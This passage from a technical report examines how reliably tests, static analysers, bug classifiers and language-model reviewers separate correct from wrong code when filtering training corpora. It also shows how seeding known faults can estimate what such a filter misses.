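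This 30% includes both kinds of error. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that barely check the requested feature. Engineers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task asked for a way to register without an email address, but its tests still supplied one.

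Fewer sources report separate rates for the two errors. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve tried ten model configurations on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge each patch. The tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Taken literally, these figures are a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, but they could also be shares of all patches. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, for which it reports 0.3% and 1.1%.

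Misses look far more common in a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading coding agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In one task, a program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so it accepted 25 patches that left out the conversion.

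The 19.8% is the share of passing patches that are wrong. The miss rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass, can be estimated from the same figures. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, making 15,000 attempts, which leaves 3,959 that failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, the original tests missed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or 36%. The rate would be higher if some of the failed patches were correct, as OpenAI's audit suggests, and lower if the new tests rejected some correct patches.

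Tests that agents write from the task description have the opposite weakness, in that they often reject correct code. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches, 88.6%, but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of wrong patches and accepted 76.5% of correct ones. The share of correct patches rejected may be somewhat lower than these figures imply, because a run without a clear result counted as neither an acceptance nor a rejection. The study also left out the easiest tasks. Still, a filter that relied on these tests could lose a quarter to a half of the correct code.

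### What makes tests misjudge code

Over-specific tests were the largest problem in the SWE-bench Verified audit, affecting 35.5% of the tasks reviewed. These tests require details of one particular solution that aren't in the task description. For example, the developers of pylint, a Python code checker, fixed one problem by adding a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A correct fix that gives the function another name fails before any test of its behaviour runs.

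Over-specific tests do less harm when a filter runs a repository's own tests on its own code, because the code already has the names they expect. They matter more when a filter judges many solutions to the same task, as it would with model-written training data. They also favour copies of the original fix over independent solutions. OpenAI describes a task whose tests need an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that the project had added this parameter.

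Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for requirements that the description left out. For example, a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in one function. The tests check all three, but the benchmark's description mentions only one. The remedy is to compare each test with the description and drop tests for behaviour that the description doesn't imply. What counts as implied isn't always clear. Lu and colleagues describe a fix to the web server Caddy whose description didn't cover the order of some network addresses or how to handle an empty setting. The official tests checked the order, while an agent's tests ignored it but required an error for the empty setting.

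A wrong reference solution can make the tests require a mistake. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the developers wrote an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of". They fixed it later, but SWE-Bench Pro had copied the tests from before the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* explains that those tests expect the operator to return "false" when 3 is compared with a list that doesn't contain it, so a correct program fails. For contest problems, He and colleagues reduced this risk by running up to eight human solutions to each problem and using only expected outputs on which two solutions largely agreed. Most repositories have just one version of the code, so this check isn't available for them.

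A filter that rejects code for a single failed test can reject many correct programs, even if each test is only slightly flaky. If each of 200 tests independently fails on correct code 0.1% of the time (an assumed rate, since the audits do not give one), the suite rejects 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, of correct programs. Rejecting a program only when the same test fails three times in a row almost eliminates these false alarms, but it also lets through real timing bugs. If a bug makes one test fail in half of all runs, the filter will keep the program seven times out of eight.

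Repeating a test doesn't help if the environment is at fault, because the test will fail every time. If a trusted solution exists, running it first in the same environment would reveal the affected tests.

### How much wrong code remains

The two error rates and the base rate determine what a filter leaves behind. Let *b* be the share of the corpus that is wrong, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The filter removes wrong code equal to *b*(1 − *m*) of the corpus and correct code equal to (1 − *b*)*f*. Among the programs that pass, the share of wrong code is

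*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

With the final CodeContests-O rates and a corpus that is 10% wrong, the wrong code that passes (*bm*) is 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.0091 of the corpus, and the correct code that passes is 0.9 × 0.894 = 0.804. The wrong share of the code that passes is 0.0091/0.8134, or 1.1%. The table gives the same calculation for a corpus that is half wrong and for both measurements of HardTests, using the average of the two types of problem that Shi and colleagues used. The amounts removed are percentages of the whole corpus.

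| Error rates used | Wrong before | Wrong code removed | Correct code removed | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests-O | 10% | 9.1% | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| CodeContests-O | 50% | 45.4% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| HardTests, from Cai and colleagues | 10% | 8.9% | 28.7% | 1.7% |
| HardTests, from Cai and colleagues | 50% | 44.6% | 16.0% | 13.7% |
| HardTests, from Shi and colleagues | 10% | 7.7% | 6.8% | 2.7% |
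| HardTests, from Shi and colleagues | 50% | 38.7% | 3.8% | 19.7% |

If 10% of the programs in a corpus are wrong, the CodeContests-O tests reject slightly more correct programs than wrong ones. If half are wrong, about nine in ten rejected programs are wrong. Dataset builders should therefore estimate the share of wrong programs before deciding whether to recheck the rejected ones.

The base rate also varies within a corpus. He et al. ran the same tests on programs two models wrote for easy and hard problems. On the easiest problems, 0.8% of the passing programs from GPT-4o were wrong, as were 4.8% of those from the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On the hardest, the figures were 17.6% and 44.1%. The wrong code that survives a filter will therefore be concentrated in solutions to hard problems, and losing those solutions seems to hurt a trained model most.

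The error rate is much lower for small repairs to nearly correct programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes 216 repairs that passed a benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. The contest site LeetCode rejected four of them, or 1.9%.

These calculations don't cover planted bugs chosen to pass the tests, for which *m* is close to 1.

### The price of stronger tests

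If a filter rejects a program for failing any test, adding a test can never raise the miss rate or lower the false-alarm rate. Across versions of CodeContests+, this trade-off worsened as the number of tests grew. Going from 25 to 62 tests per problem lowered the miss rate by 2.8 points and raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6. In a corpus of 10,000 programs, 1,000 of them wrong, that would catch 28 more wrong programs and reject 57 more correct ones. Going from 62 to 97 tests would catch only 5 more wrong programs and reject another 109 correct ones. The extra tests came from rerunning the same generators with new random numbers, so most probably repeated existing checks.

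Tests aimed at particular mistakes catch more wrong programs. Shi et al. had an agent study wrong programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests and write inputs to break them. On problems needing a special checker, the miss rate fell from 16.0% to 4.0%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 3.4% to 3.6%. The agent had already seen many of the wrong programs used to measure the miss rate, so 4.0% is too optimistic for new ones. He et al. instead asked a model to describe typical faulty approaches to each problem and write inputs that defeat them. With these and other generated inputs, 79.1% of the human-written programs that passed were correct, compared with 62.7% for tests that the model wrote directly. False alarms rose from 5.8% to 7.0%, and the whole set of tests cost about 23 cents per problem.

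Cai and colleagues found that a checker that accepts every valid answer, instead of one exact text, reduced false alarms in all the datasets but let through slightly more wrong code. This trade-off is usually worthwhile, because rejecting a program for printing a different valid answer discards correct code.

Mutants can help with both errors. Yu and colleagues had a model write altered versions of each reference fix that still passed the original tests, and three models voted on whether each version was equivalent to the fix. If a wrong version passed the current tests, a model added a test to reject it. If an equivalent version failed, a model loosened the test responsible. Equivalent mutants are a nuisance when computing a mutation score, but here they exposed over-specific tests. New tests based on coverage alone caught at least one bad patch in 198 tasks, and adding this step raised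 that number to 251.

After the loosening step, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 (10.6%) whose new tests still required details of the reference fix. They had to correct those tests themselves. Dropping the 53 tasks instead would have lowered the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683. A corpus builder who strengthens tests automatically should therefore read a sample of them, starting with those that reject the most code.

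## Reviewing code without running it

By the earlier estimates, test-based filtering would not work on 60% to 95% of repositories, because they have no tests or nobody can get the tests running. Filtering this code requires reading it instead. Three methods can do this at scale: static analysers that apply fixed rules, classifiers trained on labelled bugs, and language models asked to review the code. Language models are the most capable, but their error rates depend heavily on whether they have information about what the code is for.

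### Fixed rules

A static analyser looks for patterns that are wrong in almost any program, such as using memory after releasing it. People write the rules for these patterns. *StaAgent* (2025) counts the rules in five Java tools, which range from 162 in Infer to 704 in SonarQube.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) points out that these tools need no tests, which makes them practical for large corpora. But many need code that builds. Of the five Java tools, only PMD reads the source files directly, and the others work on the output of a build. Longer programs also produce more warnings, so a filter should rank files by warnings per line. If it ranks them by total warnings, it will mostly delete long files.

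The bigger limitation is that a rule contains no information about the task. The faulty age check from the first section, `age > 18`, would be correct for a different task, so no general rule could flag it. The tools miss most bugs even when the code would be wrong in any program. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025), the best of five analysers, CodeQL, found 31 of 112 known security bugs in C and C++ projects. The five together produced 44,332 reports, but none for most of the functions that contained a bug.

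Published error rates are scarce. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveys 246 security analysers and finds only 43 papers that report precision and 39 that report recall, while 182 show only that the tool can find some vulnerabilities. A corpus builder would have to measure a tool's error rates on their own code before trusting it, especially against deliberately poisoned samples, which a later section covers.

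### Classifiers trained on injected bugs

A classifier learns from examples instead of following written rules. Given a function, it estimates the probability that the code contains a bug. Training one takes many thousands of examples, and nobody had collected that many real bugs, so researchers took correct functions and injected a small fault into each, much as a mutation tool does.

These classifiers did much worse on real code. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that detectors that scored above 90% on injected bugs had a precision below 10% on real repositories. The paper reproduces this drop with a classifier for misused variables, where a programmer has written one variable in place of another. Replacing the injected bugs in the test set with real ones lowered recall by 56 points. Adding a realistic amount of correct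 code then lowered precision to 3%.

The cause is a distribution shift, meaning that the examples in training differ from those in use. Real bugs don't look like the injected ones used in training, and they are much rarer.

A classifier's precision falls when bugs are rare. The final test set for misused variables has 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones, or about 183 correct functions for every buggy one. The classifier trained only on injected bugs found 119 of the buggy functions and wrongly flagged about 3,350 of the correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. Its precision was therefore 3.4%. With the same error rates but equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, its precision would be 87%.

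He et al. proposed training the classifier in two phases. It trains first on about 150,000 injected bugs and an equal number of correct functions, then on a few hundred real bugs from commit histories mixed with about 100,000 correct functions. The table compares this with simpler training methods on two types of bug, misused variables and wrong operators (such as `<` in place of `<=`).

| Training data | Variables: precision | Variables: recall | Operators: precision | Operators: recall |
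|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, balanced | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs, realistic proportions | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Injected bugs, balanced, then in realistic proportions | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Injected bugs, balanced, then real bugs in realistic proportions | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

Both phases are necessary. With real bugs alone, the classifier for variables had too few examples and flagged nothing. The third row shows that realistic proportions raise precision even when the bugs are artificial, but they also greatly reduce recall.

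The full method reduced the false alarms about variables from about 3,350 to 25, but it also missed 290 of the 336 bugs, so the improvement came mostly from flagging much less code. He and colleagues then ran the classifiers on repositories they hadn't used in training and inspected 100 warnings of each type. Of the warnings about variables, 50 were real bugs. Only 6 of the warnings about operators were real bugs, because most of the others concerned style, such as comparing a value with `None` using `==`. Each classifier also covers only one of the many types of bug in a corpus.

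### Language models that know the task

A language model can compare a program with a written description of what the program should do, so the model can catch code that is sensible but wrong for its task. The other two methods were not designed to do this.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gives the most careful measurement, using 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair has a correct module and a buggy one for the same specification. In 97 pairs the bug is a real mistake by a code-writing model, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted it by hand. Simulation confirmed that every correct module passes its tests and every buggy one fails. A reviewing model saw the specification and one module at a time, could not run anything, and had to answer "correct" or "buggy" or abstain.

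| Reviewer | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Both modules judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 84.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 82.5% |
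| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false-alarm rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Together, the models raised 325 false alarms and missed bugs 59 times. In a corpus where 10% of the modules are wrong, Claude Haiku 5.5 would reject about six wrong modules for every correct one. GPT-5.4 has the same miss rate but would reject nearly three correct modules for every wrong one.

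The best of these results had lower error rates than the best contest tests in the previous section, whose error rates were both around 10%. The materials differ too much for a direct comparison, and Haiku's 1.8% is only two modules out of 114, so its true rate could be as high as 6%. Still, a model that reads a short program alongside a full specification can plausibly judge the program about as well as a typical test suite.

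The false alarms had three main causes. Models misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those for how many bits a result has. They also invented requirements that weren't in the specification, and objected to legal but newer forms of the language.

Some of the apparent misses were faults in the tests. Mahmud originally had 120 pairs, but in six of them the supposedly buggy module did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 original misses. The reviewers were right to accept these modules, which a test-based filter would have rejected.

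#### Changing how the model answers

The default instructions asked for a verdict and then a reason. Reversing the order and telling the model to trace the logic step by step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Most of the gain came from the order. For the three models that benefited most, putting the reason first added 8 points on average, while asking for a careful trace after the verdict lowered accuracy by about 1 point. In one case, Gemma 4 answered "correct" and then explained why the module was buggy.

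The change also made some models more lenient. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Fewer false alarms are worth the extra misses for general noise, but probably not for planted bugs.

Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict didn't help, because more than nine in ten modules received the same verdict all five times. Comparing two different models is more informative. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those. A corpus builder could act on the verdicts where two such models agree and send the rest to a person. However, Mahmud picked this pair after seeing the results, so the verdicts they agree on would probably include more errors in another sample.

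#### Real bugs and mutants on the same designs

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module. The 12 models missed the bug in 28 of 504 judgements of real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 judgements of mutants (1.8%). Ten of the models missed more real bugs than mutants.

Mahmud suggests that a mutant has one visibly odd symbol, while a model's own mistake is in code written to look right. The numbers are small, and Llama 3.3 accounts for 13 of the 37 misses, but the result agrees with what He and colleagues found for classifiers four years earlier. Testing a reviewer on mutants will probably underestimate its miss rate, here by a factor of three. This matters for the next section, on measuring filters with inserted faults and on CriticGPT, a reviewer that OpenAI trained on inserted bugs.

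#### From hardware to ordinary software

These rates may not apply to a typical corpus. False alarms could be less common for Python, because models have seen much more Python than Verilog and hardware code has its own pitfalls, such as values that change only on a clock signal. Other differences could make false alarms more common in a typical corpus. The modules have only 6 to 134 lines, need no other files, and all come with a specification. Most of the correct modules also come from a public benchmark, so a model may recognise them from its training data.

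The closest study of Python is *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026). They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, then asked five models whether each program met its description. In the simplest version of the test, the model answered only yes or no, while in the fullest it also had to explain a "no" and fix the code. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

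| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with reason and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with reason and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |

So models tend to reject correct code outside hardware too. Miss rates were again lower, between 2.4% and 17.1% on HumanEval when the models gave only a verdict. Those rates could understate how often models miss natural bugs, because the HumanEval bugs were injected.

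Asking for a fix made every model reject more correct code. A likely reason is that instructions about what to do after a "no" suggest that "no" is the expected answer. The models still gave their verdict before their explanation, so the explanation could not have informed it. A corpus builder should therefore ask for the reasoning before the verdict and request a fix only in a separate step.

Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of them the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain. A simple safeguard is to ignore any rejection that doesn't name a specific input, the output the program would produce and the output the description calls for. For the remaining rejections, a second model can trace the program on the named input.

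Current models probably do better than these five. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which reasoning models judge code better than other models. The MBPP descriptions are also very short, so some of the extra requirements may have been reasonable guesses. The Python figures confirm which way reviewers tend to err, but they are a poor guide to how often a model from late 2026 would err.

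### Language models that have only the code

Most files in a raw corpus have no task description, so a reviewer has to infer what the code should do from names, comments and the surrounding program, then look for places where it does something else.

Paina, Müller and colleagues built the largest test of this, *PROBE* (2026). They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025, then searched the 13,254 commits of the next 18 months for every bug the maintainers fixed. They kept the 2,457 bugs that already existed on that date, gave ten models the old versions of the repositories, and counted how many of these bugs each model found.

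When asked to audit each repository in a single request, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs across all 20 repositories and found 0.6% of the known ones. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the code into 740 small groups of files and started a separate session for each, with a summary of the project and excerpts from related files. Claude Sonnet 5 then found 7.9% of the known bugs, and GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the most, 20.8%. No model had a precision above 8.1%.

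Recall varied widely between projects. Averaged over the models, it was about 3% for sqlglot, which translates between database languages, and over 40% for liquidjs, a template engine. It was 25% for TypeScript overall and 11% for Python.

#### Low precision with mostly valid findings

Paina and colleagues had a panel of models check 100 findings from each of nine models. The panel confirmed about 85% of the findings it could decide, although a precision of 8.1% would normally mean that more than nine in ten reports were wrong.

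The two figures are compatible because only findings that match bugs the maintainers fixed within 18 months count toward precision here. Of 1,000 typical findings, about 70 match one of those bugs, and the panel would confirm 67 of them. It would also confirm about 780 of the other 930. Roughly 850 of the findings are therefore real bugs, but only about 70 count toward precision.

Even a tool that reported exactly the bugs the maintainers will eventually fix would score badly. Paina and colleagues estimate that the maintainers will fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs in these snapshots within five to ten years. Only 2,457 of those fixes came in the first 18 months, so the tool's precision measured against those fixes would be between 26% and 47%.

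The 85% figure is probably a little high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without knowing the panel's verdicts, confirming 103, rejecting 34 and remaining unsure about 43. Leaving out the unsure cases, 75% were valid. Whenever the researcher and the panel reached opposite verdicts, the panel had accepted the finding. The share of valid findings also varies by model, from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

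Validity is the more useful measure for a corpus filter, since a bug is wrong code whether or not anyone fixes it. Errors in the list of known bugs explain only a little of the low recall. A hand check of 100 entries rejected 12. If 12% of the whole list is wrong and no model matched those entries, the best recall would be 23.6% instead of 20.8%, so the model would still have missed more than three-quarters of the bugs that maintainers found worth fixing.

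#### Different bugs from the ones people fix

Models and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. A missing branch for a kind of input the program should support made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only on a particular system or when somebody looks at the output on a screen.

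Mutation tools mostly change operators and constants, so their mutants resemble the bugs that models find most easily. The tools rarely produce anything like a missing feature. This is another reason a reviewer that does well on mutants may do poorly on the bugs people run into.

The models also largely find and miss the same bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a known bug if all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had found it, and a 5% chance if none had. Adding more models of this kind therefore helps less than one might hope. Combining five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 raised its recall from 15.9% to 26.7%, but still missed most of the known bugs.

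A smaller benchmark, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), shows the same pattern. Two models reviewed 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. They found 18% to 33% of the bugs with a precision of 3% to 5%, yet a judging model rated 48% to 84% of their comments useful. "Useful" includes suggestions about style, so these shares aren't directly comparable with the 85%. When Pereira and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to look again for anything it had missed, the share of bugs it found rose from 27% to 33%, but the share of useful comments fell from 84% to 66%.

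### What a model review costs

A single review of the 1.14 million lines of code in the *PROBE* repositories cost between $8 and $1,185, or about $0.007 to $1.04 per thousand lines. The table scales these costs to a corpus of ten billion lines.

| Model and effort | Recall | Cost of one run | Per thousand lines | Ten billion lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | $8 | $0.007 | $70,000 |
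| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 7.6% | $15 | $0.013 | $130,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | $73 | $0.064 | $640,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | $131 | $0.115 | $1.1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 16.9% | $678 | $0.59 | $5.9 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | $1,185 | $1.04 | $10.4 million |

The most expensive review costs about 150 times as much as the cheapest and finds four times as many known bugs. Most of that improvement is available for much less money. Going from GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest effort to GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort adds 3.5 points of recall and costs about $9 million more.

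The 2,457 known bugs amount to 2.2 per thousand lines. If the whole corpus were like these repositories, ten billion lines would contain about 21.5 million bugs that maintainers would fix within 18 months. The cheapest review would find 1.1 million of them, and the most expensive would find 4.5 million and miss 17 million.

Checking the findings costs far more than producing them. The panel cost $0.86 per finding. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort reported 2,027 bugs, which scales to about 18 million findings in a ten-billion-line review, and checking them all would cost $15 million. For GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, checking would cost $62 million. A corpus builder would have to check only a sample, use a cheaper judge, or choose a finder whose reports are mostly valid and accept its mistakes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looks like the best value on these figures, because it costs little and 94% of its sampled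 findings were valid. However, it came out after the 18 months had ended, so its training data may include some of the fixes.

These estimates are probably optimistic for the code that most needs reviewing. All 20 repositories are active projects with passing test suites, and each model worked in a container with the project's dependencies installed. The models mostly read the code, but they could have run it. The panel had to demonstrate each bug with a real input, which is much harder when a program doesn't build. The budget also assumes that the project summaries add little to the cost.

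Even so, reading code costs less than trying to run it. If the million repositories in the earlier budget averaged 10,000 lines, they would total the same ten billion lines. Trying to get all the repositories running would cost about $2.2 million, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Luna's most thorough review.

### Acting on a finding

Deleting every file with a reported bug would remove much of a corpus. The *PROBE* repositories have 4,468 files, and the known bugs alone average more than one for every two files. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort reported almost two per file. Most of those reports were probably right, but they were about popular, well-maintained projects that any corpus builder would want to keep. About 84% of the bugs the models reported cause trouble only on a specific input, and a file with one such bug can still be mostly good training material.

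A model review of raw files is therefore better for ranking them than for deciding which to delete. A dataset builder could drop the files with the highest number of serious findings per line, or give them less weight in training. This fits the earlier result from *OpenCodeInstruct*, where a model judge's ratings beat weak tests.

Repair is also possible if the reviewer has identified the right fault. Mahmud checked the explanations for all 1,309 correctly flagged modules and found that 94% named the real defect. Weak reviewers did much worse. Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%, so a repair based on its explanation would often change the wrong thing. Without tests, nothing would catch such a repair, so it is safer to keep the old version unless a second model confirms both the fault and the fix.

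Luo, Zafar and colleagues argue in *CODE-AUGUR* (2026) that a report with no findings doesn't show whether the code is sound or the reviewer relied on a false assumption. Their example is a function in Little CMS, a colour-conversion library. The function appears to ensure that two descriptions of a pixel have the same number of channels, so an agent reading it would conclude that the code is safe. But one special value skips the comparison, and a crafted file can use that value to make the program read past the end of its memory. Luo and colleagues have the agent write down each such assumption as an assertion, which another program then tries to break by running the code on many inputs. Code that won't run can't be tested this way, so a builder can't treat files with no findings as verified.

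## Seeding known faults to measure what a filter misses

The error rates in the last two sections come from contest submissions, repair tasks and circuit designs, so they may not hold for the corpus someone wants to filter. A direct check is to insert known faults into a copy of that corpus, run the whole filter on it, and count how many get through. The hard part is making these inserted faults, or seeds, as difficult to find as real ones.

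### Running the audit

An audit of the whole filter has six steps:

1. Draw programs at random from the corpus, including ones that can't run.
2. Put one fault into a copy of each. Confirm that it really is a fault with a private test that the filter never uses or, if the code won't run, by having a person read it.
3. Make a duplicate of the corpus in which the seeded copies replace the originals. Hide the list of seeds from the filter and from the people running it.
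4. Run every stage of the filter on both the duplicate and the original corpus.
5. Record the stage at which the filter drops each seed.
6. Delete the duplicate, train only on the filtered original, and search the training set for any seeds that have leaked in.

The seeded copies have to replace the originals. If both were in the dataset, a deduplication stage might delete a seeded copy as a near-duplicate, and the audit would wrongly count that deletion as a detected fault.

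Running the filter on the original programs as well provides a control. Suppose the filter drops 160 of 200 seeded programs, but also drops the originals of 40 of those, perhaps because their tests need a database. Those 40 can't show whether the filter detects seeded faults. It dropped 120 of the remaining 160 seeded programs, so the detection rate is 75%, not 80%.

The record of stages matters because a filter can perform poorly overall even when its test stage performs well. Suppose 400 of 1,000 seeds are in repositories whose tests run, and the tests catch 300 of them. A model then reads the remaining 700 programs and catches 140. The tests miss 25% of the seeds in code they can run, but the whole filter misses 56% of all seeds.

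### From seeds to missed faults

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea of seeding to H. D. Mills. Seeding adapts a method for counting wildlife. In an example from *Fault-Based Testing*, biologists release 1,000 tagged fish into a lake, and anglers later catch 50 tagged fish and 300 untagged fish of the same species. The anglers caught one in 20 of the tagged fish, so the lake probably held about 6,000 untagged fish.

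Let *S* be the number of seeds, *D* the number of seeds the filter catches, and *R* the number of real faults it catches. The estimated total number of real faults is

*R* × *S* / *D*

Suppose the filter caught 150 of 200 seeds and 90 real faults. It caught 75% of the seeds, so the 90 are presumably about 75% of the real faults. That gives a total of 90/0.75 = 120 real faults, of which the filter missed 30. The standard error is about 8, so chance alone could put the number missed between about 14 and 46.

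*R* includes only confirmed faults. If the filter also rejected 60 correct programs and we counted them as faults, *R* would be 150, and the formula would give 200 real faults with 50 missed. When there are too many rejected programs to check them all, checking a random sample is enough to estimate how many contain a real fault.

The formula assumes that seeds and real faults are equally easy to find. If the filter catches 75% of the seeds but only half of the real faults, it missed 90 of the 180 real faults, three times the estimate of 30. *Fault-Based Testing* compares this mistake to tagging one species of fish to count another.

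*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* also covers errors grouped by difficulty. Suppose half of the 200 seeds are easy and half are hard, and the filter catches 95 easy ones and 55 hard ones. If 35 of the 90 real faults it found are easy and 55 are hard, the estimated totals are 37 and 100. The estimated number of missed real faults is then 47, compared with 30 when difficulty is ignored, because a larger share of the real faults than of the seeds is hard.

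### When the filter misses nothing

A filter that catches every seeded fault in an audit may still miss others. If its true miss rate is *m*, it catches all of *n* independent seeds with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If a filter catches all of 300 seeds, its miss rate for faults of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

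The rule also shows how many seeds an audit needs. To cut the insecure code in a fine-tuning set from 20% to 1%, a filter must miss less than 4% of it, as calculated earlier. Showing this takes at least 75 seeds with the relevant kind of security flaw, none of them missed.

The seeds also have to be independent, so an audit should use one seed per repository where possible. If 300 seeds were spread over 10 repositories, the same few good test suites could check all of them.

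### Inserted faults are often too easy

Engineers who study fault tolerance inject faults into software to see how the rest of the system responds, and they have long worried about whether those faults are realistic. Madeira, Costa and Vieira (2000) found in *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection* that the tool Xception could not reproduce about 44% of the real software faults they examined.

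Many of the faults that tools can inject are so easy to find that they would rarely remain in released software. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. Regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, consistently caught up to 72% of the injected faults. The share varies widely, though. *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010) put it at 15% in an experiment with over 40,000 faults in a database system.

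Easy seeds can make the estimate of missed faults far too low. Suppose 144 of the 200 seeds in the example (72%) are so easy that any tests would catch them. The filter caught 150 seeds, so it caught only 6 of the 56 harder ones. If the real faults are all as hard to catch as those 56, the 90 it found come from a total of about 840, and it missed about 750. This case is extreme, but the overall detection rate is still 75%, the same rate that led to the estimate of 30 missed faults.

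How hard the seeded faults should be to detect depends on the data. Developers have usually tested released code, so most of its easy faults are gone. Model-written exercises that nobody has run may still contain many easy faults, in which case easy seeds are realistic.

Natella and Cotroneo propose a classifier that automatically removes unrepresentative faults. A corpus builder could do something similar, but must not use the filter's own tests to choose which faults to seed. If the builder discarded every fault those tests catch, only the ones they miss would remain, and the measured miss rate would be 100%.

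The tests that expose seeded faults can also differ from those that expose real ones. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared mutants with 86 real faults in programs that train neural networks. These faults make the trained network give more wrong answers instead of crashing the program. Because training is partly random, they trained each version five times and recorded how often each test input exposed its fault.

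They measured coupling as the share of a mutant's exposing inputs that also expose the real fault. For most ways of altering the training code or data, the median was above 0.5. They also measured overlap, the number of inputs that expose both divided by the number that expose either, and its medians were only about 0.15 to 0.25. For example, if 20 inputs expose a mutant, 50 expose the fault and 10 expose both, the coupling is 10/20, or 0.5, but the overlap is 10/60, or 0.17. Seeding this mutant gives no information about the other 40 inputs that expose the fault.

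### Seeds that arise the way real bugs do
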